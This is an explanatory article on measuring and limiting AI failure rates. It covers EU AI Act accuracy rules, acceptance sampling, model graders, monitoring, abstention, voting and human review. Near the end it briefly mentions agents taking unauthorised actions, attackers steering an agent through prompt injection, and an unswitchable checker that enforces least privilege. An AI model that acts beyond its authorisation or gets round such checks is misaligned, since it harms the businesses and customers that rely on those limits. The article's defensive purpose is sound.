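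The article gives no number. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble, the level should suit the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Because the state of the art changes, a detector that is acceptable today may fall short once its rivals improve. A weakness that every product shares may also count as the state of the art.

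Suppliers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, compliance starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers set these later dates in July 2026. The preamble of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that suppliers would need.

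Those standards matter because a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Work on a separate standard for accuracy began only on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The draft of that standard offers terminology, requirements and guidance and is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is therefore unlikely to set a limit on, for example, how many cancers a detector may miss.

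Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who wrote before the postponement, expected the standards to prescribe procedures and let suppliers, and ultimately the authorities, decide which error rates are acceptable. They argue that European standards bodies tend to avoid hard ethical questions and that scientists don't agree on acceptable rates for most uses.

Setting a single acceptable failure rate in law could do harm. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no" might match the 99.8 percent accuracy that one skin cancer app advertises, yet it would miss every case. Aviation can use fixed numbers across many designs because it limits harmful events instead of wrong outputs. Regulators could try the same with AI systems in other fields, but they would first have to agree on how serious each harm is, such as wrongly refusing someone a university place.

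For now, the company that sells the system usually makes the first decision about what is "appropriate". Most suppliers are allowed to assess their own compliance, although some products, including many medical devices, need an independent assessment. The people who write the standards will also influence what counts as appropriate. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes how the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards writers' work more open.

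### Who bears the tolerated errors

The people who choose an acceptable failure rate are often not the ones who suffer the failures. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to look for fraud. Each missed fraud costs the office $1,000, and each false alarm costs it $50 in staff time. By the threshold formula, the office should investigate anyone whose chance of fraud is above about 5 percent. But an investigation also stops the family's payments, and an innocent family loses another $1,000 in late fees and borrowing. Including that loss raises the threshold to about 51 percent. The office can save money by investigating many families who are probably innocent, and its calculation will look correct because it leaves out their losses.

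Even if the office counted everyone's losses, the total would not show who bore them. A failure rate of 1 percent could mean a small risk for every family, or repeated investigations of the same few because the model misreads their irregular incomes. Those families might reasonably object that nobody asked whether they would accept the errors so that other people's claims could go through faster.

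The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a high-risk system's technical documentation to give its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for, as well as overall. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a test set with the right mix of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis has to be very large. A smaller test set may match each characteristic separately and still contain too few Black women, for example, to show how well the model works for them.

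A regulator could go further and set a minimum for every group, but that can hurt the people it should protect. If screening had to find at least 75 percent of cancers at every level of breast density, the AI-supported method in the Swedish trial would fail, because it found only 71.1 percent in women with extremely dense breasts. Those women would then go back to the older method, which found 60 percent.

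## How testing, release and monitoring change

An online shop wants a language model to answer customers' questions about returns, such as whether they can still send back boots they bought five weeks ago. The model receives the question, the customer's order record and the shop's returns policy, and writes a reply. The shop expects 10,000 questions a day and will accept wrong replies to at most 1 percent of them.

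Teams typically release ordinary software only when it passes every known test. That rule would not work well for AI models. If the limit is 1 percent wrong replies, a model that gets 0.5 percent wrong is twice as good as required, but it will answer 299 test questions without a mistake only about 22 percent of the time. Greig Cowan of the British bank NatWest argues in *On the empirical and non-deterministic nature of AI systems* (2025) that teams need performance figures with confidence intervals instead.

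### Ordinary tests for the surrounding code

Much of the feature is still ordinary code. It looks up the order, works out the last day for a return, checks that the person asking is the buyer and saves the conversation. These functions have specifications, so one failed test still blocks the release.

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) keeps the usual sequence of tests: unit tests for small pieces of code, integration tests for pieces working together, system tests for the whole product, and acceptance tests for whether it suits its users. It adds two levels, usually between unit and integration testing. Data quality testing examines the data developers use to produce the model, and model testing checks that the model performs acceptably in its intended use. A company that uses a supplier's model has to leave most of the data quality testing to the supplier.

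Programmers can test the surrounding code by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns prepared replies, some empty or garbled, and checking that the code handles each one correctly. These tests give the same result every time.

Code review is useful for the functions around a model but reveals little about the model itself. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains that a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and that a reviewer can't tell from them whether the model is reliable.

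### Accepting a version by sampling

Manufacturers can rarely inspect every part in a delivery, so they test a random sample and accept the delivery if no more than a set number of sampled parts fail. The US military used this method, called acceptance sampling, to check equipment deliveries. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies it to the labels that people attach to data.

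Every such plan has two risks. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a version that is wrong too often, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting one that is good enough. If a plan uses n tests and allows c failures, a version with a true failure rate of p passes with probability

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = c. To limit the consumer's risk to 5 percent, the shop sets p to 1 percent and looks for the smallest n that brings the sum down to 5 percent. If it allows no failures, n is 299, as the rule of three suggests. Allowing one failure takes 473 tests, and allowing two takes 628.

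| Plan | Passes if the true rate is 0.1% | Passes if it is 0.5% | Passes if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 299 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| At most 1 in 473 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| At most 2 in 628 | 97% | 39% | 5% |

The three plans protect customers equally well against a version that is wrong 1 percent of the time. The larger plans reject fewer good versions, but even the largest rejects a version with a 0.5 percent failure rate more often than not. To accept that version 95 percent of the time without raising the risk to customers, the shop would need about 3,140 questions and allow 22 failures. Improving the model may be cheaper, since a version that is wrong once in 1,000 replies nearly always passes a 628-question test.

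An operating characteristic (OC) curve plots the chance of passing against the true failure rate. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* recommends these curves for weighing the cost of testing against the producer's and consumer's risks. Ready-made factory sampling plans may not suit the shop, because they can favour the producer. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) examined ISO 2859-1 plans for batches of 1,200 items and found a low risk for the producer but a high risk for the consumer. With some of the small samples, a batch that only just passed was almost certain to miss the quality limit.

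The shop has to choose its plan before it sees any results. Suppose it tests 299 questions, finds one failure, and then adds 174 more so that it can switch to the 473-question plan. A version that is wrong 1 percent of the time then has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. Statisticians have designed two-stage plans, but these set the limits for both stages in advance. Repeated submissions raise the risk of passing a bad version even more. If developers submit ten versions that are each wrong 1 percent of the time, each tested on new questions, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass.

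The shop chooses the 628-question plan. Testers pick past questions at random, and staff who handle returns grade the replies. They first have to agree on what counts as wrong. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks the information and hands the question to a person. If the shop does the same, it should also track how many questions the model hands over. Pan and colleagues count a right answer that rests on unsound reasoning as a failure. A customer who gets the right deadline may not care, but the same reasoning could give the next customer a wrong one.

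### Subgroups and severe mistakes

A version can pass the shop's plan and still fail one group of customers, as the train detector failed wheelchair users. Suppose 1 percent of questions come from people who received the item as a gift. A model that gets 30 percent of those questions wrong, and 0.1 percent of all others, has an overall failure rate of about 0.4 percent. The plan's 628 random questions would include only about six from gift recipients, so this model would pass 54 percent of the time.

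Fifty extra gift questions would expose the problem. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024) likewise recommends testing on data sets with known groups.

Holding every group to the 1 percent limit is hard. If the shop has ten groups and demands 299 clean tests in each, it needs 2,990 tests, and a model that is wrong once in 1,000 replies in every group will pass in all ten only 5 percent of the time. A looser limit for single groups is more practical. Allowing at most one failure in 93 tests per group supports a limit of 5 percent, and the same model will pass in all ten groups 96 percent of the time.

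Some groups need a larger share of the tests than of the questions, because mistakes there do more harm. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, worked out how to divide tests of self-driving cars on this basis. They estimate a situation's chance of failure as 1/(2 + t) after t tests without a failure, then multiply that by how often the situation arises and how severe a failure would be. Testers choose the numbers of tests that make the total across all situations smallest.

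Suppose 1 percent of the shop's questions concern damaged batteries, which can catch fire in the post, and the shop counts a mistake on these as 25 times as bad as any other. If it divides 600 tests in proportion to use, only six will cover batteries. Using 200 of the 600 for batteries instead cuts the estimated total risk to about a ninth, because six tests without a failure are very weak evidence. These 600 tests have to be separate from the 628, which must remain a random sample of what customers ask.

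### Tests without an answer key

Grading each reply is slow because staff have to read the policy and the order record. A metamorphic test needs no answer key. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example, if the model replies on 20 March that a customer can still return boots bought on 1 March, it should also accept the same boots bought on 5 March. If it doesn't, at least one reply is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Rewording the question or changing the customer's name shouldn't affect the answer either.

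A program can generate thousands of these pairs from old questions, as long as each reply contains a yes or no that the program can compare. But a model that consistently applies a 14-day limit instead of the shop's 30-day limit would pass them all.

For a few outputs, the shop allows no failures. The model must never reveal another customer's address or tell anyone to post a damaged battery. One violation blocks the release, however well the model does otherwise. Testers should also write questions that try to provoke these forbidden replies. A program can easily check for leaked addresses by searching each reply for any address that isn't the customer's own. But even 30,000 tests without a leak could not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which would mean one leaked address a day at this shop.

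### Grading by another model

A second language model can grade replies much faster than staff can, but it makes mistakes too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends using the same grader for every version under comparison, because a change of grader could look like a change in the model.

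The shop can correct for the grader's mistakes if it knows how often they happen. Let s be the share of wrong replies that the grader marks as wrong, and f the share of right replies that it marks as wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the grader marks a share q = s × p + f × (1 − p) of all replies as wrong. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the grader marks 220 of 10,000 replies as wrong, so q is 2.2 percent. Staff have checked a sample of its grades and estimate that s is 90 percent and f is 1.5 percent. The corrected failure rate is then about 0.8 percent, and most of the 220 are false alarms.

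When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate, f. The result would be 1.35 percent if f were 1 percent, and about 0.2 percent if f were 2 percent. Staff who found 15 false alarms among 1,000 correct replies couldn't rule out either value of f.

Staff can get a more reliable estimate by reading all 220 marked replies and a random sample of the others. Suppose they find mistakes in 71 of the marked replies and in one of 1,000 sampled unmarked replies. The 9,780 unmarked replies would then contain about ten mistakes, bringing the total to about 81, or 0.8 percent of all replies. Staff would have read 1,220 replies instead of 10,000. But an estimate based on a single missed mistake is imprecise. At 95 percent confidence, the unmarked replies could contain as many as 46 mistakes, and the failure rate could be about 1.2 percent.

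The shop therefore keeps human grading for its 628 acceptance tests and uses the model grader for larger jobs that only need to detect big changes. The network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to focus on whatever a machine scores easily. A grader may reliably check whether a reply gives the right deadline but judge poorly whether a worried customer would understand it.

### Comparing two versions

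A few months later, the supplier offers a newer model. On 10,000 stored questions, the old and new versions each give 100 wrong replies, so both are 99 percent accurate. If they share only 40 of these errors, the new version fixes 60 old errors and introduces 60 new ones. Staff who had learned where the old version tended to fail would have to learn where the new one does.

Comparing the versions question by question also helps to show whether a difference is real. Suppose the new version gives 80 wrong replies and the old one 100. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which is better. The answer depends on the rest:

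| | Mistakes mostly shared | Mistakes mostly different |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions wrong | 70 | 20 |
| Only the old version wrong | 30 | 80 |
| Only the new version wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Chance of so uneven a split between equally good versions | 0.2% | 11% |

The totals are the same in both columns. If the versions share most of their mistakes, the new one is very probably better, but if they share few, the difference could easily be luck. Santhanam accordingly says that a team whose product contains a learned model needs to be able to diagnose differences between successive builds.

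A language model's replies also vary from run to run, so testers should run the old version twice on the same questions. If it gets 30 of them right in only one of the two runs, some of the differences between the old and new versions' results probably come from this variation too.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates variation between questions from variation between repeated replies to one question. It applies the method to 22 language models and three public benchmarks. On two tasks, table reading and logic, a set of models averaged roughly 83 percent. Replies to the same question were more consistent on the table task, but that task had more variation between questions.

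NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions it represents. A clear difference between two models on the fixed set may not be enough evidence that one would do better on similar questions. The shop needs evidence about the wider population because its customers won't repeat the stored questions word for word.

### Staged release and monitoring

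The shop gives the new version to 1 percent of customers first, then to 10 percent, and then to everyone. This limits the damage from any problem the tests missed. If the version got 20 percent of real questions wrong, it would give about 20 wrong replies a day in the first stage, compared with 2,000 if everyone had it. But the first stage brings in only 100 questions a day, so it takes three days to collect enough replies for even the smallest acceptance plan.

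After the full release, staff grade a random sample of 1,000 replies each week. Complaints can't replace the sample, because a customer who is wrongly told "yes" is unlikely to complain until the warehouse refuses the parcel. But complaints can reveal problems that planned tests miss, as users' reports about Claude did for Anthropic in 2025.

The shop uses a control chart, another tool from manufacturing, to decide when a bad week needs investigation. The chart plots the number of failures each week and marks the range that chance would normally produce. If the usual failure rate is 0.5 percent, a sample of 1,000 contains five failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The upper limit is usually set three standard deviations above the average, which is about 11.7 here, so 12 failures would trigger an investigation.

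Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in three and a half years. If the failure rate doubled to 1 percent, the chart would have about a 30 percent chance of detecting the increase each week, so detection would take a little over three weeks on average. A rise to 2 percent would almost always show up in the first week.

These limits assume that failures are independent. If failures cluster enough to double the variance, as they did in Waymo's monthly counts, the shop should raise the trigger from 12 to 15. Pan and colleagues suggest also watching for changes in the inputs, in how often the model declines to answer, and in how often people overrule it. These signals can give earlier warning because nobody has to grade replies to collect them, but they don't measure the failure rate.

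The shop also sets an error budget, the number of failures it will accept over a period. Operators of online services use such budgets for downtime. A service that promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The shop's 1 percent limit allows 3,000 wrong replies among 300,000 questions a month, and a model with a 0.5 percent failure rate produces about 1,500. If a bad change raises the rate to 4 percent for three days, the month's total rises to about 2,550, which leaves little room for another risky change. Once the budget runs out, the team stops adding features and works on reducing failures. The budget excludes leaked addresses and dangerous advice about batteries, because the shop accepts none.

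### Retesting after a change

When programmers change a line of ordinary code, they can often trace which functions depend on it and retest those functions. They can't do the same for the prompt, the shop's standing instructions to the model, because the model processes all of it before every reply. A new sentence about gifts might alter answers about batteries, so any change could mean retesting everything.

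The team can still save work by running the old and new versions on the stored questions, having the model grader mark the replies, and asking staff to read only those where the grades differ. If the new version looks sound, the team then runs the acceptance plan with new questions. Reusing the same 628 questions would gradually make the plan worthless, because developers would adjust the prompt to suit those particular questions. ISO/IEC's quality guidance similarly requires one set of data for choosing a model and another for the final test.

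The shop may need to retest even if nobody changes the model or the prompt. If it extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days, many of its answer keys become wrong, and staff have to correct them before retesting. Cowan describes data as both the specification and the evidence of correctness for such systems, so when the data changes, the team must check the model again.

A change in the mix of questions is another reason to retest. If gift questions rose to 10 percent of all questions in January, the model that gets 30 percent of them wrong would fail on about 3.1 percent of questions overall. For self-driving cars that move to a new city, Haensel and colleagues propose collecting driving data from the whole fleet, recalculating the risk, and running extra tests if the risk has risen above the limit.

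### One reported failure

If a user reports that `next_date` returns 29 February 1900, a programmer repeats the call, gets the same wrong date, finds the missing century rule and adds it. The programmer also adds a test for 1900, which will fail if the mistake comes back, and can then close the report.

Suppose a customer complains that the shop's model refused to take back boots they had received in exchange for another size. Under the shop's policy, the returns period restarts after an exchange, so the reply was wrong. The team has saved the request along with the model version, prompt and order record. It runs the request 20 times, and the reply is wrong six times.

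The team first looks for an ordinary defect, as Santhanam recommends. If the surrounding code had sent the model an old copy of the policy, a programmer could fix that like any other bug. But the model received the right information, so the team tries 50 other questions about exchanges and finds 14 wrong replies. If exchanges make up 1 percent of all questions, about 28 customers a day are getting wrong answers, which justifies a repair. If all 50 replies had been right, the team might have just recorded the complaint by topic, likely cause and severity, and waited to see whether similar ones followed.

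The team adds an explanation of exchanges to the prompt and tries 50 new questions. The model gets one wrong. The repair has worked, but it doesn't guarantee that the customer who complained would get the right reply next time. The team also has to repeat its other tests in case the new text has made other replies worse.

A severe failure needs a faster response. If the model reveals someone's address, the shop should switch the feature off immediately, without waiting for a second case.

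### Reliability programmes and official guidance

Other industries have long recorded failures, looked for causes, made repairs and checked the results. Engineers call this a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Pan and colleagues (2026) make it the last part of a reliability programme for AI.

The programme starts with a written definition of failure and of the operating conditions. Engineers then list how the system could fail, why, how they would notice and what would prevent it. Pan and colleagues sort these failures into four levels:

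- **Component:** the model makes a wrong prediction, for example, or a search returns the wrong document.
- **Operating loop:** an agent skips a check or keeps retrying without limit.
- **Conduct:** an agent does something that nobody authorised.
- **Network and governance:** several agents repeat one another's mistakes, or nobody has clear responsibility for stopping them.

Testing before release and monitoring afterwards provide evidence of an AI component's failure rate. Retraining, a new policy or a tighter restriction counts as a repair, and engineers compare the failure rate before and after each repair.

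To make that comparison, they need to know how much people used the system. Pan and colleagues show why with Californian records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox only 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high. Cruise's rate fell by about 7 percent a month and Pony AI's by about 14 percent. Waymo's fell by about 2 percent a month, which was too little to distinguish from chance once the researchers allowed for clustering. The researchers conclude that the honest response to Waymo's figures was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. The shop could make the same mistake by crediting a repair for a fall in complaints that happened only because customers asked fewer questions.

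The programme uses well-tried methods, but its worked examples come from cars and image recognition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that no public record yet links AI agents' failures in the field to how much people used the agents. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured how much their recommended controls on agents' information, memory and actions improve reliability in use.

Official guidance for a feature like the shop's is still incomplete. ISO/IEC's quality guidance, which is due for revision, gives no thresholds because these vary by system. The ISO/IEC testing specification calls for teams to repeat model tests periodically after release. Its companion document on verification and validation is a 2026 draft. The part closest to the shop's needs, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, was in early drafting in mid-2026.

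NIST published two drafts on AI evaluation in 2026. The January draft, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The August draft, presented in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, is a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. According to Pan and colleagues, the stages are to state the objectives, build evaluations that suit the context, take the measurements and question the resulting evidence. Comments on the August draft closed on 6 October.

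There is little public evidence on how many companies work in these ways. Cowan describes practice at a single bank, where specialists used to build and validate models for tasks such as detecting fraud. Software teams can now add a powerful model through a simple interface, without those specialists. Cowan warns that these teams may struggle to understand the risks or their organisation's existing controls, including independent validation of models.

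## How a system is designed around a component that can be wrong

A system can fail less often than the model inside it. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose doors close when a vision model detects nobody in the doorway. The model will sometimes miss a passenger, so the door also has a pressure sensor to stop it from closing on anyone. Suppose the model misses one passenger in 100 and the sensor fails one time in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the door closes on one in a million passengers who stand in the doorway.

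The same door can also trap a passenger when an operator overrides both protections. If an override is in force for one closing in 10,000, and the operator can't see the doorway, the door closes on about one such passenger in 10,000. That is a hundred times the previous figure, and a better vision model would hardly change it.

### Checking each output

In the doer-checker pattern, one component acts and another intervenes when it detects a mistake. Suppose a model gives 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A checker that catches 90 of them lets 10 through, so the failure rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

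If the checker also stops 5 percent of the correct outputs, that is another 495. Staff then have to handle 585 outputs, most of them correct. If they get 2 percent of these wrong, they add about 12 mistakes, more than the 10 the checker missed.

Designers look for a checker that uses different evidence from the model, because a checker that could always recognise the right answer could often replace the model. For example, if a model sets a train's speed, a gyroscope can measure how far the train leans in a curve, and a simple controller can brake when the train leans too far.

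For text, the checker is often a second language model, and the share of errors it catches depends on how much it looks up. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers planted one wrong figure in each of a set of AI-written company briefs. An AI reviewer that could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time caught none of the wrong figures without lookups, 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine.

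Missing information is harder to catch than false information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the systems together may also have raised many of them.

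In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues at the company Composo found the same weakness in models that compare AI-written medical notes with a transcript of the consultation. They gave each model a flawed note and a correct version of the same note. With ties counted as half, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when something had been left out, where guessing would give 50 percent.

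Detection improved when the checker listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of complete ones. If 100 of 1,000 notes had omissions, this checker would flag 37 of them, along with 56 complete notes. Correcting the flagged omissions would lower the failure rate only from 10 percent to 6.3 percent.

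### Declining to answer

A system can also decline the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Researchers describe such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its failure rate, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. This failure rate is often called selective risk. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Chow's 1970 work on the best tradeoff between misclassifying a case and rejecting it.

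Suppose a model attaches a confidence score to each of 10,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong:

| Answers the system gives | Coverage | Wrong answers | Failure rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100% | 100 | 1% |
| The 9,500 most confident | 95% | 40 | 0.42% |
| The 8,000 most confident | 80% | 16 | 0.2% |

Declining the 500 least confident answers prevents 60 mistakes, but declining another 1,500 prevents only 24 more. The gain depends entirely on the confidence scores. If they were unrelated to correctness, the system's 8,000 answers would include about 80 wrong ones, and the failure rate would still be 1 percent. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage because a system can give fewer wrong answers by answering less. A system that always declines has zero coverage and no defined failure rate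 among answered cases, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes.

A better score can let a model answer many more questions at the same failure rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports results for a small model, Qwen-7B, on a set of school science questions. With a score based on the probabilities the model gave to its own answers, it could answer fewer than 1 percent of the questions at a failure rate of 10 percent. When the researchers had the model verify its answers and used the result as the score, it could answer 46 percent at the same failure rate. The improvement was much smaller on a test of common misconceptions.

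Whoever chooses the cut-off has to allow for the chance that a measured failure rate is low by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that uses a separate set of questions with known answers. It calculates an upper confidence limit on the failure rate at each cut-off, then picks the cut-off that lets the system answer the most questions while keeping that limit within the target. Suppose the table above came from such a set and the target was 0.5 percent. The system couldn't use 95 percent coverage, because the upper limit there is about 0.55 percent at 95 percent confidence. It could use 80 percent coverage, where the limit is about 0.3 percent. The calculation holds only while new questions resemble the ones in the set.

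People have to answer the questions the system declines. In the 80 percent row, there are 2,000 of these, and they are probably harder than average for people too. If a cancer detector is least confident about scans from mobile machines, which are used for patients too ill to move, those patients will wait longest for a diagnosis.

### Several models and a vote

Engineers often install three copies of an important part and accept whatever at least two of them report. If three models are each wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

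3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three models each make mistakes 1 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote fails about 0.03 percent of the time, a 34-fold improvement over a single model. But if a tenth of each model's mistakes come from a cause that affects all three, the vote fails about 0.12 percent of the time, four times as often as with independent mistakes.

N-version programming applies the same idea to separately written versions of a program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted each version only after it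 passed 200 tests.

In a million further tests, six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Programs from both universities shared faults, which Knight and Leveson did not blame on the specification. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases.

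Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen versions would fail together about 37 times in a million tests, while a single version failed about 700 times on average. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about one joint failure. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

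Language models have made it easier to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. But the models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

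This can make a vote less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for the average model and 90.5 percent for the best. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

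Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting on a task with legal consequences. Three models had to read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard statements for a substance. Each model processed nine substances ten times, and three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons.

| | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
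| Majority vote | 1 of 90 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 wrong results, but GPT-5-mini alone made no mistakes. The vote's one failure in 90 isn't clearly worse than none, and the evidence is weaker than it looks because all of Gemini's mistakes concerned a single substance. A designer deciding whether to pay for three models should still compare the vote with the best of them rather than the average.

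The one wrong vote came from the way the system combined answers. A technical fault had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and Qwen had left out a hazard. If the voting step fails with probability v, and enough models fail to spoil the vote with probability q, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)q

Extra models can reduce q but not v. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if the voting step failed 5 percent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

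Voting works better when the right answers are all the same and the wrong ones differ, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains. If a model solves a mathematics problem in 40 percent of its runs, and its wrong runs all end in different numbers, the most common answer is right. Repeating the question can't help when the model gets it wrong every time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when counting the Ds in its name.

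Designers can also treat disagreement between components as a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control system, in which two separately written programs continuously compare results. If they differ too much for too long, the system disconnects, and backup procedures let the flight continue safely. Suppose two models are each wrong on 1 percent of cases, and both make the same mistake on 0.25 percent. If they are never both wrong in different ways, they disagree on 1.5 percent of cases, and a system that declines to answer those is wrong on about 0.25 percent of the rest. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) applies the idea to language models. For one pair of models on a broad knowledge test, the fifth of answers with the least sign of disagreement were almost all correct.

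### People who review the output

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In 2026 New York's court system published a rule that judges may adopt, which tells people who use AI in court filings to "carefully review" them. Williams (2026) objects in *From Process to Evidence* that nobody has good evidence of how often such a review catches wrong legal output. A reader can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a document points to an important precedent it omits.

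Researchers have measured how often people catch errors in other fields, often by planting mistakes. In PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, and 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants mostly from nursing assessed clinical recommendations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians assessed radiology diagnoses.

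The last column of this table applies each catch rate to a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time:

| What people reviewed | Mistakes they caught or rejected | Failure rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to patients | 25–35% | 0.65–0.75% |
| Ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 0.56% |
| Clinical recommendations | 50% | 0.5% |
| Radiology diagnoses, standard answer | 69–75% | 0.25–0.31% |
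| Radiology diagnoses, list of possibilities | 20–37% | 0.63–0.8% |

The two radiology rows differ only in how the model presented its answer. Physicians were much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when the model put it at the top of a list of possible diagnoses. The experts who rated teaching videos also raised false alarms by objecting to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

These estimates may be optimistic for a model that is rarely wrong. More than a fifth of the draft replies contained planted errors, but a reviewer who encounters one mistake in every 100 outputs may stop looking for them.

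A wrong output can also mislead people who would have been right without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent for inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent for very experienced readers.

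Review can work much better than this. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The clinicians may have had an easier task, since someone who has just dictated a note knows what it should contain.

### Limits that hold whatever the model outputs

Some wrong outputs will get past every check, so designers also restrict what a wrong output can do. A thermostat's software can refuse any setting outside 15 to 25 degrees. The model inside it may still make a room uncomfortable, but it can't freeze the pipes. If a shop's agent can refund at most $50 at a time and $1,000 a month, its wrong refunds can't cost more than $1,000 a month, even if every output is wrong or an attacker controls the agent through prompt injection.

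Such a limit is conventional code with an exact specification. Programmers can test it as they would test `next_date`, and one refund of $51 would reveal a defect. But the limit also blocks some right outputs, so a customer who is owed $60 has to wait for a staff member.

Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The agent gets only the permissions its task needs (least privilege). A separate program, which the agent can't change or switch off, checks each action before it affects anything outside the system. If one agent passes work to another, the program should compare each action with the original authorisation, because agents can make permissions less precise when they summarise them for each other.

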